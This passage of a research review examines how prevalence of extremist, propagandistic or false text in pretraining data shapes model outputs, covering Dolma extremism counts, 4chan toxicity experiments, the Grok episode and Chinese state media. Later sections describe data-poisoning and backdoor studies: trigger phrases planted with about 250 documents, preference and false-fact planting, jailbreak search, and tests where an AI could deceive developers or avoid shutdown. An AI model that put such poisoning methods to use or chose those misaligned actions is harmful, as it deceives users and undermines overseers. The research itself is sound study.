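- J.M. Berger, who studies extremism, defines it as the belief that an in-group's success or survival always requires hostile action against an out-group. Verbal attacks count as hostile action.
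- Alex Schmid, a terrorism researcher, lists traits of politics outside the mainstream, such as intolerance, hostility to democracy and a preference for violence over persuasion.

The classifiers tested were Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and two Qwen models. Each applied the definitions both separately and together. The table shows the results for the combined definition.

| Model | Flagged | Upheld by GPT-4o mini | Upheld share of sample |
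|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,262 | 280 | 0.14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 986 | 274 | 0.14% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 526 | 241 | 0.12% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 390 | 217 | 0.11% |

Llama flagged more than three times as many documents as Gemma, but the upheld counts differ by less than a third. Llama also flagged more documents under Berger's definition alone (1,356) than under all three together, which couldn't happen if it applied the definitions consistently.

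Mattheis found ten extremist texts among the 30 upheld ones. Nine were right-wing, including two that called for violence, and one was left-wing. The texts that were neither extremist nor hate speech included violent or fiercely partisan posts and political discussions from other regions that Mattheis couldn't classify without more context.

Of the 30 texts, ten were extremist and six were hate speech. If the same share holds for the 217 documents that Gemma upheld, about 116 of them are extremist or hate speech. Nikolaev and Mattheis round this down to 100, or one document in 2,000. Dolma has about 5 billion documents apart from code, so that rate implies 2.5 million such documents. Nikolaev and Mattheis claim only "hundreds of thousands", to allow for a tenfold overcount.

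This estimate is easier to defend as a lower bound than the raw count, because it leaves out extremist documents that the first model missed and uses the expert reading to correct for documents that both models wrongly flagged. But the correction is based on only 30 texts. The 95% confidence interval for the share is about 36% to 70%, which corresponds to between 78 and 152 extremist documents in the sample.

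None of the 30 texts contained jihadist narratives, and only one was a news story about jihadist terrorism. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms remove jihadist material more strictly because it is the main focus of official lists of terrorist organisations. Dolma's choice of sources could also explain the absence. Even with none found in 30 texts, jihadist narratives could still make up almost 10% of the upheld documents, or about one document in 10,000 overall.

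If prevalence determines how easily a stance is elicited, white nationalist views should be easier than jihadist views to elicit from a model trained on Dolma. Nikolaev and Mattheis measured only prevalence and did not try to elicit extremist views from any model, so their study doesn't test this prediction.

### Why an older estimate was so much higher

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) examined 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl, a web archive that many training corpora draw on. Three automatic detectors flagged 4.02%, 5.24% and 6.38% of sites for hate speech. These rates are roughly 40 to 60 times the 0.11% that Gemma and GPT-4o mini agreed on.

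Much of the gap comes from what the detectors counted. The detector with the highest rate flagged a site if it contained at least three words or phrases from a list of hateful terms. Requiring only one would have raised the rate to 17.78%, and requiring ten would have lowered it to 1.16%. A page can contain three slurs without promoting an ideology, for example if it quotes them to condemn them.

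The other two detectors were trained on social media and forum posts labelled as hateful. One also picked up debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories, which are closer to extremism. Many of the sites the other flagged were pornography that described violence against particular ethnic groups. Each of the three detectors found real hate speech that the others missed.

Differences in definition explain only part of the gap. Luccioni and Viviano did not have a second model recheck the flagged pages, so false positives may have inflated their rates. They also studied the unfiltered crawl, whereas Dolma includes already filtered text from C4. The two estimates are therefore a poor guide to whether the web became less hateful between 2020 and 2026.

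### Adding 4chan to the training text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on elicitation in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo on C4 and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its lack of moderation. They kept the amount of C4 text constant while raising 4chan's share of the total from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and trained two models at each share to reduce the effect of chance.

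To measure toxicity, they had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two benchmarks. ToxiGen contains statements about 13 demographic groups. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) contains unfinished passages that can lead models to produce toxic text. An automatic tool scored each continuation from 0 to 100.

Li and colleagues then tried to suppress the toxicity. They prompted the models to write respectful text. They also tried steering, which identifies patterns of internal activity associated with toxicity and shifts the model away from them as it writes, and post-training on comparisons between better and worse answers. The table compares the models trained with no 4chan text and with 10% 4chan text.

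| Method | ToxiGen, 0% 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Post-training on comparisons | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without suppression, more 4chan text made the base model more toxic, as the frequency-copying model predicts. With suppression, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained without it, on both benchmarks and under every method. With steering, toxicity was lowest when the share of 4chan text was 10%. It rose at higher shares but stayed below that of the steered model trained without 4chan.

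Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how a model stores concepts. A model represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity, and it has to fit more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. They measure the overlap as

entanglement of concept i = the largest |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

Here v_i and v_j are directions of length 1. If a concept's entanglement is 0.8, moving one unit along its direction also moves some other concept by 0.8, whereas at 0 no other concept moves. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare concept fell as its share of the training data rose. A model trained on more toxic text may likewise represent toxicity more separately from other concepts, which would make it easier to suppress toxicity without damaging anything else.

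The larger models provide some support for this. Simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained with 25% 4chan than from that of the model trained without it. Weak steering also did little damage, raising the 10% model's error in predicting ordinary text from 2.62 to 2.65. But the strong steering that produced the very low toxicity score of 2.6 raised this error considerably, to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the model trained without 4chan.

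The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. Li and colleagues used an automated method to search for prompts that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time on the model trained without 4chan and 38.5% of the time on the one trained with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

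This experiment addresses the question more directly than a correlation does, because the researchers controlled the training text. However, it measured toxicity rather than stance, so a politely written manifesto could score low and an insult with no political content could score high. Even the smallest amount of 4chan they added was 5%, about 100 times the 0.05% of documents that Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate to be extremist or hateful in Dolma. The results therefore can't show whether removing such a small share would make a model safer or harder to control.

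### Grok's instructions changed, but had the model?

In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies on the social network X. According to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

xAI blamed the chatbot's instructions. Its explanation, which the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, is that an update on the night of 7 July accidentally added a set of old instructions to the public account. The update was live for 16 hours. By testing the instructions, xAI traced the posts to three lines, which told Grok to be unafraid of offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI reported that these lines made Grok reinforce hateful views already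 present in a thread. It deleted the instructions and described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model".

If that account is right, an extremist stance became much easier to elicit while the pretraining text stayed the same. An instruction to match a hateful thread would make the model give more weight to sources that sound like the thread, as with the forum slang in the earlier supplement example.

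More than Grok's instructions may have changed. Musk announced on 4 July that Grok was significantly improved, and the computer scientist Talia Ringer thought the update was probably an early release of Grok 4, the next model (Click2Houston, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok gets an update*, 2025). In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing of New York University argued that a change in training was a more likely explanation than a line in the prompt. However, he was speaking before xAI published its explanation, and about a different line, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI had added that line over the holiday weekend, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. The July update also can't explain why Grok had expressed doubt in May that six million Jews died in the Holocaust, a remark the Senate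 letter cites.

Other evidence supports xAI's explanation. CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update* attributes the posts to Grok 3, the existing model. xAI reported that no other service using its models was affected, and the blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, found reports of the behaviour only from the public account, not the private chatbot. But the public account and the chatbot normally gave quite different answers, so the comparison can't rule out a change to the model behind the public account. thezvi also doubted that a prompt change alone would have had this effect on other companies' chatbots.

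The instructions probably triggered the worst posts, since xAI tested them directly. It is unclear whether xAI had also altered the model in the preceding days. The new model could produce similar material on request. Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment* describes a test in which Grok 4 adopted that tone and warned against Jews. CNN repeated the test over several days before Grok 4 stopped responding that way.

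Neither episode can show how much extremist text a model must be trained on before it produces such text. xAI had not published Grok's training data, so nobody outside the company could compare how prevalent antisemitism was in it and in another chatbot's data. Messing argued only that a model pretrained on such text may imitate it.

### Filter it out or keep it with context?

The case for filtering is that post-training may hide extremist text without making a model forget it. Nikolaev and Mattheis warn that because models can memorise passages word for word, even a small amount of extremist text could still reach users, and that repeating it without commentary could make the views seem normal. They leave open whether to remove the text or keep it with context, but consider it urgent to address the problem before post-training. Gehman and colleagues found that further pretraining on chosen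 text made models' unprompted output less toxic, but that some prompts could still elicit toxic text.

Extremist and hateful text is hard to filter out. Luccioni and Viviano tested a common quality filter, which scores pages by how closely they resemble good text such as Wikipedia. One detector flagged 5.77% of the highest-scoring third of pages for hate speech, compared with 5.24% of all pages. Blocking websites may not help much either. Nikolaev and Mattheis found that the extremist and hateful texts Mattheis had identified each came from a different domain, and that most of the openly extremist sites contributed only one document to the sample.

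Li and colleagues argue that developers should judge training data by how the model behaves after post-training, rather than assume that removing toxic data helps. In their experiment, models trained on more 4chan data were better at recognising toxic text and easier to steer. This is a good argument for testing filters on finished assistants, but the result depends on developers suppressing the toxicity, and anyone who downloads a base model gets the more toxic version.

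A third option is to keep the text and add context. Li and colleagues compared their method with an older one, in which developers label training text as toxic or non-toxic and then prompt the model with the non-toxic label. The older method reduced toxicity on ToxiGen to 19.0, compared with 41.4 for the model trained on C4 alone, but on RealToxicityPrompts only from 31.2 to 30.1. A label contains much less information than a historian's commentary on a manifesto, so the test doesn't show how well fuller context would work.

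A filter could also remove text that opposes extremism. Deleting everything that Gemma flagged and GPT-4o mini confirmed would remove about 5.4 million documents from Dolma. That is only 0.1% of the corpus, but if Mattheis's sample is typical, about 700,000 of those documents would be news reports. Experiments that filter other harmful material, discussed later, test removal more directly.

Sometimes a document's context is present on the original website but missing from the corpus. One of the extremist or hateful documents in the Dolma sample came from an investigative archive of leaked chats. A visitor to the archive would know that the chats came from extremist groups, but that information would be missing from the training data if it included only the messages.

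## Does state-controlled media in training data shift model answers?

Research on state propaganda links training text to models' answers more directly than research on extremism does. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, measured how much text in a public corpus repeats Chinese state media, trained a model on more of that media, and compared commercial chatbots' answers in different languages. They measured favourability towards China's government and leaders in default answers, so the results don't show what a persona or a persistent user could elicit.

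### Copied wording in Chinese training text

The researchers compared two collections of what they call state-coordinated media with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a multilingual web corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens. One collection held 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

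To find copied text, they looked for shared sequences of five words. If no sequence repeats within a document, their measure is

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in document A × sequences in document B)

For example, a web page with 900 sequences and an article with 400 might share 120. Their similarity is 120 / √(900 × 400), or 0.2, which was the cut-off for a match. Two annotators read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

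About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

A match shows copied wording, not support for the government, so the 24% is not a support ratio. Most matched pages shared only some passages with state media. A critical article could match because it quotes an official speech at length, and the count would miss a page that praises the government in its own words. Waight and colleagues think their count is too low because it misses most of the indirect ways the state influences what people write. Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would keep most of the copied text.

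Developers of commercial models rarely publish their corpora, so researchers in the second study looked for traces of state media in the models' output. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first half of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. A phrase counted as memorised if changing fewer than about 40% of the characters would turn the model's ending into the real one.

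The models memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, which was at least as high as the rate for ordinary phrases. The state phrases were less predictable by a statistical measure, so the models probably didn't just guess them. But the researchers chose common and distinctive phrases, so these rates don't show how much state media the models memorised overall. Completing an official slogan also doesn't necessarily mean that a model endorses it.

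### Three sets of Chinese documents

The third study tested whether such text can change a model's stance. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained very little Chinese, on one of three sets of up to 64,000 documents.

| Training documents | Matched to the scripted news by | What the set contains |
|---|---|---|
| Random Chinese web pages | Length | Ordinary Chinese text and the opinions common in it |
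| Other news under state control | Topic, year and length | Coverage of similar subjects that the government did not script |
| Scripted news | – | Articles based on government scripts |

They then gave every version the same short post-training, mostly in English, and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a version that had received only the post-training.

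After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. With 144 questions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 73% to 87%. All three sets made the model's answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect.

Training on scripted news shifted the model's answers more than training on other news or random Chinese web pages. The extra effect probably comes from how the government presents events, since the other news covered similar subjects and the web pages were also in Chinese.

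The matching used only broad topics such as business and finance, so scripted articles might still have covered leaders more often than the other news did. The other news was also under state control, so the gap between the two sets leaves out part of the state's influence.

The share of more favourable answers measures how often the model's answers shifted, but not how far. Some shifted a lot. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original version said yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy. Others hardly changed. The original version already described local elections as fair to a certain extent, and the version trained on unscripted state news gave the most critical answer. GPT-4o also rated each answer individually, and scripted news again produced the largest rise in favourable answers.

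One of the paper's reviewers objected that commercial models are trained on a far more varied mix, in which propaganda is a small fraction. The researchers replied that propaganda is a large fraction of the text about Chinese leaders and institutions, but they agreed that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism. The scripted news came late in the model's training, when documents tend to have more influence. Translating the post-training examples into Chinese also weakened the effect. The main result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B.

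### The same question in Chinese and English

If Chinese training text shapes a model's answers in Chinese more than its answers in English, the model should answer the same question differently in the two languages. The fourth study tested this on commercial models. Nine annotators compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one to a Chinese prompt and one to its English equivalent. The researchers translated one answer in each pair into the language of the other so that the annotators couldn't tell which answer came from which prompt.

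On questions about China, the annotators judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

The researchers also used language models to judge a larger set of answers. GPT-4o judged answers from itself and GPT-3.5, and Claude Opus judged answers from itself and Claude Sonnet. The answer to the Chinese prompt was judged more favourable to China in 88.2% of comparisons for Opus and 68.8% for Sonnet, and in 84.0% for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5. The larger model from each developer had the larger gap, as the frequency-copying model would predict if larger models match the text in each language more closely. The fifth study found a difference in the same direction using 952 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had asked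 ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These two studies compare languages rather than training corpora, so they can't show that state media caused the gap. Ordinary Chinese writers may be more favourable to China than people writing in English. The third study gives this explanation some support because random Chinese web pages also made Llama 2 more favourable. Post-training might also restrain a model less in Chinese than in English.

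State influence is hard to separate from ordinary opinion because the government also removes criticism. Suppose 300 Chinese documents support a policy and 300 oppose it, so 50% are supportive. If the state publishes another 300 supporting articles, that share rises to 67%. If it instead deletes 200 of the opposing documents, the share rises to 75%. A search for copied scripts would detect the added articles but not the deletions, so the first study may miss much of the effect that state control has on the balance of the corpus.

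### Other countries and newer models

The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Each country's own media therefore probably supply much of the training text in that language. The researchers asked four models about each country in its own language and in English. In countries with less press freedom, the answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than those in English. In the freest countries, there was little difference, or the answers in the national language were slightly less favourable.

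This is a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways. For example, models may have less training text in Turkmen or Tajik than in Swedish, and so handle those languages less well. To check whether models were more positive in some languages regardless of the subject, Waight and colleagues also asked about the United States and China in each language. Press freedom generally didn't predict how favourable those answers were, although models were somewhat more favourable to China in languages from less free countries. This makes general positivity a poor explanation, but it doesn't rule out ordinary patriotism in the training text.

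The researchers have since repeated three of the studies on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Cross-National Audit* reports the same link between low press freedom and favourable answers. The results aren't directly comparable with the originals, because the new analysis drops any prompt that a model refused in either language. According to *Model Audit*, the original analysis included refusals in the judge's comparisons, where they usually lost to full answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the prompts, and GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5%.

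The researchers also changed the memorisation test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, they let newer models write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones, and adjusted the prompt because some models commented on the phrase instead of continuing it. A difference in memorisation rates between old and new models could therefore come partly from the change in the test.

A small gap between languages doesn't mean a model is neutral. *Cross-Model Audit* points out that DeepSeek V4 Pro is favourable towards China in both Chinese and English, so comparing its answers in the two languages reveals little. In the original paper, an earlier DeepSeek model gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o did on 99% of prompts. DeepSeek's training text could explain this, but so could its post-training and the Chinese rules it has to follow.

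### How much propaganda gets through?

A state could also write propaganda aimed at language models. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of articles. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in the web archive Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each crawl contains roughly 2 billion items, so these pages would make up only 0.002% of a crawl even if they were all in the same one.

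DFRLab predicts that this text will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It could not test this on Pravda articles because most of them were newer than the training data of Llama 3.1 405B, the base model it used. It instead tested an older article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times, and the model reproduced it almost word for word when given its opening sentence. This shows that the model had memorised the article, but not that it would repeat those claims when asked about the laboratories.

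The number of archived pages didn't reliably predict memorisation. DFRLab found nearly 10,000 archived pages from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian influence operation, but could not get the model to reproduce any of its articles. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them. DFRLab also sampled archived pages from Glassbridge, a network of sites that spread Chinese state media, and those pages contained no article text. A count of web addresses can therefore greatly overstate how much propaganda a model was trained on.

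Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text added by outsiders to other people's web pages could reach a training corpus. They simulated the process on archived pages, without adding anything to live sites, and multiplied three probabilities:

share of pages included = share that can carry such text × share where the text is captured × share that pass the filters

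The result was 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 0.13% of pages. That is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of documents in Dolma 3. But 0.13% is the share that would get through if outsiders added text to every page that could carry it. The estimate also ignores websites' protections against automated posting, so it may be too high, and it relies on one set of filters. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. In a test of this step, about 65% of the documents kept the added claim.

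### Share of the corpus and share of the topic

Propaganda can be a tiny part of a corpus and still make up much of the text about one subject in one language. Suppose 3% of a corpus is in Chinese, 0.5% of the Chinese documents mention a certain political body, and 24% of those repeat state wording. Documents that repeat state wording about that body are then 0.03 × 0.005 × 0.24, or 0.0036%, of the corpus. But when someone asks about that body in Chinese, the relevant documents are the Chinese ones that mention it, and 24% of those repeat state wording.

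The third study by Waight and colleagues suggests that the narrower share matters more. The 6,400 scripted articles that shifted Llama 2's answers contained at most 3.3 million tokens, less than 0.0002% of the 2 trillion it had already been trained on. The effect was largest in Chinese and smaller in English. Among the other languages tested, it was largest in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. Training on the articles last probably increased their influence, so the same number spread throughout pretraining might have less effect.

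A small share of the corpus can also be many documents. Graf and colleagues trained models from scratch on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. They measured how often the models gave a higher probability to statements favouring the promoted company than to the same statements with the names swapped. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, over a model trained without the passages. The token counts are calculated from the size of each model's corpus.

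| Model size (parameters) | Share of training text | Added tokens | Increase before post-training | Increase after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

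Before post-training, the number of added tokens predicts the increase better than their share of the corpus. When the added tokens made up 0.001% of the corpus, the larger model shifted almost four times as much as the smaller one, but it had trained on 20 times as many of them. When the two models had trained on similar numbers of added tokens, they shifted by similar amounts, although the larger model's capacity may also have helped it learn the preference. Beyond a few million tokens, adding more had little effect.

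Few ordinary web pages compare Citroen with Renault, so the added passages probably made up most of the text on the subject even at the lowest dose. With little opposing text to outweigh, that could explain why the amount mattered so much in this experiment. On Chinese politics, where state media appears alongside other writing, the balance between the two within the language may matter more. A direct test would keep the number of scripted articles fixed and add either critical Chinese articles or unrelated English text. If the effect depends on the scripted articles' share of text on the topic, only the critical articles should make the model much less favourable.

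Post-training on general chat and safety examples, which included none of the added passages, greatly reduced the preference in the larger model. The remaining increase of two or three points is hard to distinguish from zero because there were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies. Graf and colleagues warn that the risk may be greater in languages with less text online, where the same number of added pages would make up a larger share of the training data.

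## What happens when researchers change how often a stance appears?

A correlation across claims can't show whether models endorse magnet therapy because of its high support ratio or because it sounds plausible. Researchers can find out by changing the training text about a single claim, because its plausibility then stays the same:

effect of the added text = elicitation rate with it − elicitation rate without it

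The two models must have the same size and post-training, and their pretraining text must differ only in how often the stance appears. Even then, two training runs on identical text can differ by chance, so several runs at each frequency give a more reliable answer than one.

The experiments with planted medical misinformation, 4chan posts and scripted Chinese news all used this method. Four other studies add evidence on dose, model size and post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) added text about AI systems that behave well or badly. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) planted text for four purposes, one of which was to make models prefer a product or believe a false fact. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) varied the share of false statements in a mixture of true and false ones during continued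 pretraining to see how models respond. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents it takes to plant a hidden trigger, a phrase that sets off unusual behaviour.

| Added text | Model size (parameters) | Dose | Effect | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI behaving well | 6.9 billion | About 1% of tokens | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% | 9%, compared with 34% without the text |
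| AI behaving badly | 6.9 billion | About 1% of tokens | Misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% | Lower than without the text |
| Promoted products and false facts | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.1% of tokens | Models preferred the promoted answer more often | Persisted |
| False answers to settled questions | 0.5 to 7 billion | 10% to 100% of continued pretraining | False answers rose from 5–9% to over 55% | Not tested |
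| A trigger phrase followed by gibberish | 600 million to 13 billion | 250 documents | Gibberish after the trigger | Not tested |

### Text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

Tice and colleagues wanted to know whether warnings and science fiction about dangerous AI make models behave more dangerously. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions that put an AI in a difficult situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving the AI's developers or avoiding shutdown.

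For 2,671 of the questions, language models wrote news articles, research papers, science fiction and other documents about AIs in similar situations. On average, each question had about 2,800 documents in which the AI acted well and about as many in which it acted badly. Tice and colleagues trained one model on ordinary web text plus the documents showing good behavior, another on web text plus those showing bad behavior, and a third on web text alone.

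The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they tested whether the models had learned something more general. Training on aligned text cut the rate of misaligned choices on these questions from 40% to 6%, while training on misaligned text left it at 40%.

The frequency-copying model has trouble explaining why the same dose had such different effects. Suppose N documents in the web text bear on a question, and 45% of them favour the misaligned action. If D is the number of added documents, then

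misaligned text: (0.45N + D) / (N + D) = 0.51, so D ≈ 0.12N

aligned text: 0.45N / (N + D) = 0.09, so D = 4N

The aligned dose would have to be about 33 times as large as the misaligned one, but the two doses were nearly equal. The 45% might not reflect the web text at all, since a model that couldn't tell the two actions apart would also choose the misaligned one about half the time. That could explain the 45%, but not why thousands of examples of misaligned behaviour barely changed it.

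Timing may also matter. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only near the end of base-model training, they used far less text, but the effects on the base models were larger in both directions. After post-training, a model that had received aligned text only in the last 1% of its training made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had received about ten times as much aligned text, spread over the whole of training.

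All the models went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and then 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. The figures of 9% and 34% in the table come from a test in which the prompt also told the model to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on misaligned text throughout pretraining ended up less misaligned than the one trained on web text alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target, which is also how Li and colleagues explained their 4chan result. However, some models that received misaligned text late remained more misaligned after post-training.

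Training each model was expensive, so Tice and colleagues did only one run per condition. The 36-point fall is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 6-point rise could be. The results also may not apply to harmful stances, because the experiment measured which of two actions a model chose for an AI assistant. A model might learn how assistants behave more readily than it learns a position on vaccines or migration.

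### Planted preferences and false facts

The belief experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to testing a stance, because it tested whether models would favour one answer to a disputed question. They trained models of five sizes on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, of which they had planted 0.1%, or 100 million tokens.

Three of the four aims persisted through post-training:

- **Gibberish:** After a trigger phrase, the models produced gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts. This persisted even when the planted text was only 0.001% of the data.
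- **Repeating the prompt:** After a trigger, the models repeated text that a user might want to keep private. In models with more than a billion parameters, this revealed more of the text than a handwritten request to an unaltered model did.
- **Changing beliefs:** The models favoured the promoted products and false facts, with no trigger needed.

The fourth aim, making models comply with harmful requests after a trigger, failed. The models could not reliably write coherent answers to such requests even before post-training, so post-training was not the reason. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this behaviour needs more planted text.

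For the belief experiment, the researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons. They picked the favoured product at random, but for the factual comparisons they always favoured the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. Each pair had 50 questions. They planted text that answered 40 of these in favour of the chosen side, and kept the other 10 for testing.

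They then compared the probabilities of two prepared answers to each test question, one for each side. After post-training, the altered models gave the promoted answer the higher probability more often than unaltered models did, for both products and facts. One altered model with 7 billion parameters also wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

This is good evidence that repeated text can change a default stance and that the change can survive post-training. But a test that compares two prepared answers can detect a preference that seldom appears in what the model writes. How well the change survives also varies between experiments. When Graf and colleagues planted preferences between similar pairs of companies, post-training removed most of the effect in their larger model.

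If the 100 million tokens were divided evenly, each comparison received about a million. Even for Mont Blanc and Everest, there was probably far more planted text than ordinary text comparing the two directly, so it is unclear whether the result came from the number of planted documents or from their share of the text on the subject.

### Mixing true and false statements

Churina and colleagues controlled that share. They gave four Qwen2.5 models continued pretraining on statements about 52 settled facts, such as the name of the rubber object that hockey players hit. Some documents gave the correct answer ("puck") and others a false one ("ball"). The documents imitated several styles, including news, forum posts and academic writing.

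When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% false, they did so 27% to 33% of the time. At 90% or more, the rate exceeded 55% and peaked at about 64% in the largest model. The abstract gives the rate as over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100% false, but the detailed results support that only at 90% and above.

The share of false answers follows the share of false training text more closely than these figures suggest, because typically 25% to 35% of the models' answers matched neither option. If 30% matched neither throughout, false answers made up about 10% of the rest when 10% of the text was false, 43% when half was, and 86% when at least 90% was. The frequency-copying model predicts 10%, 50% and 90% to 100%.

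Krestnikov found a similar pattern when the wrong solutions to mathematics problems all followed one false rule. When correct solutions made up 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% of the text, the models preferred them in 47%, 28%, 15% and 10% of comparisons. When wrong solutions were more common, the models preferred them at a rate higher than their share of the text.

Churina and colleagues found that a model's preference on a question often stayed the same for much of training and then flipped quickly. When all the statements were false, a shift appeared after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. The change carried over to questions in Russian, but there the models more often gave an answer that matched neither option.

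Two features of the experiment make it harder to apply these results to pretraining. First, the continued pretraining contained only the disputed facts, whereas pretraining mixes each claim with trillions of words about other things. Second, the total amount of text was fixed, so going from 10% to 50% false statements multiplied the number of false statements by five and nearly halved the number of true ones. The experiment therefore changed both the number of false statements and their ratio to true ones.

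### Why 250 documents were enough

Souly and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They trained models on 6 to 260 billion tokens, using more text for larger models, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in all.

A hundred documents were too few to make the models produce garbled text after the trigger, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers judged success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, which measures how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 meant the writing was noticeably garbled, and 250 documents produced rises of more than 200.

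The number of planted examples also predicted success for other behaviours. In one test, Souly and colleagues resumed training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%, but models that had seen the same number of them switched at similar rates. In another test, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained the finished model further on a small dataset) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the ordinary training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

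Further training on clean text weakened the German trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether triggers planted in pretraining survive post-training. In its own account of the work, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

A larger model might also need a smaller share of planted text. Gu and colleagues' formula for the minimum frequency of a fact predicts a 34-fold fall from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, more than enough to offset the 22-fold fall in the planted share. Souly and colleagues partly ruled this out by training their two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. The number of planted documents still determined success, but these runs covered only a fourfold range in the amount of text.

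### Count or ratio?

The results of Souly and colleagues don't conflict with those of Churina and colleagues, because Souly and colleagues changed the planted documents' share of the whole corpus, while Churina and colleagues changed the share of false statements among all statements about the same fact, which is the support ratio for the false answer.

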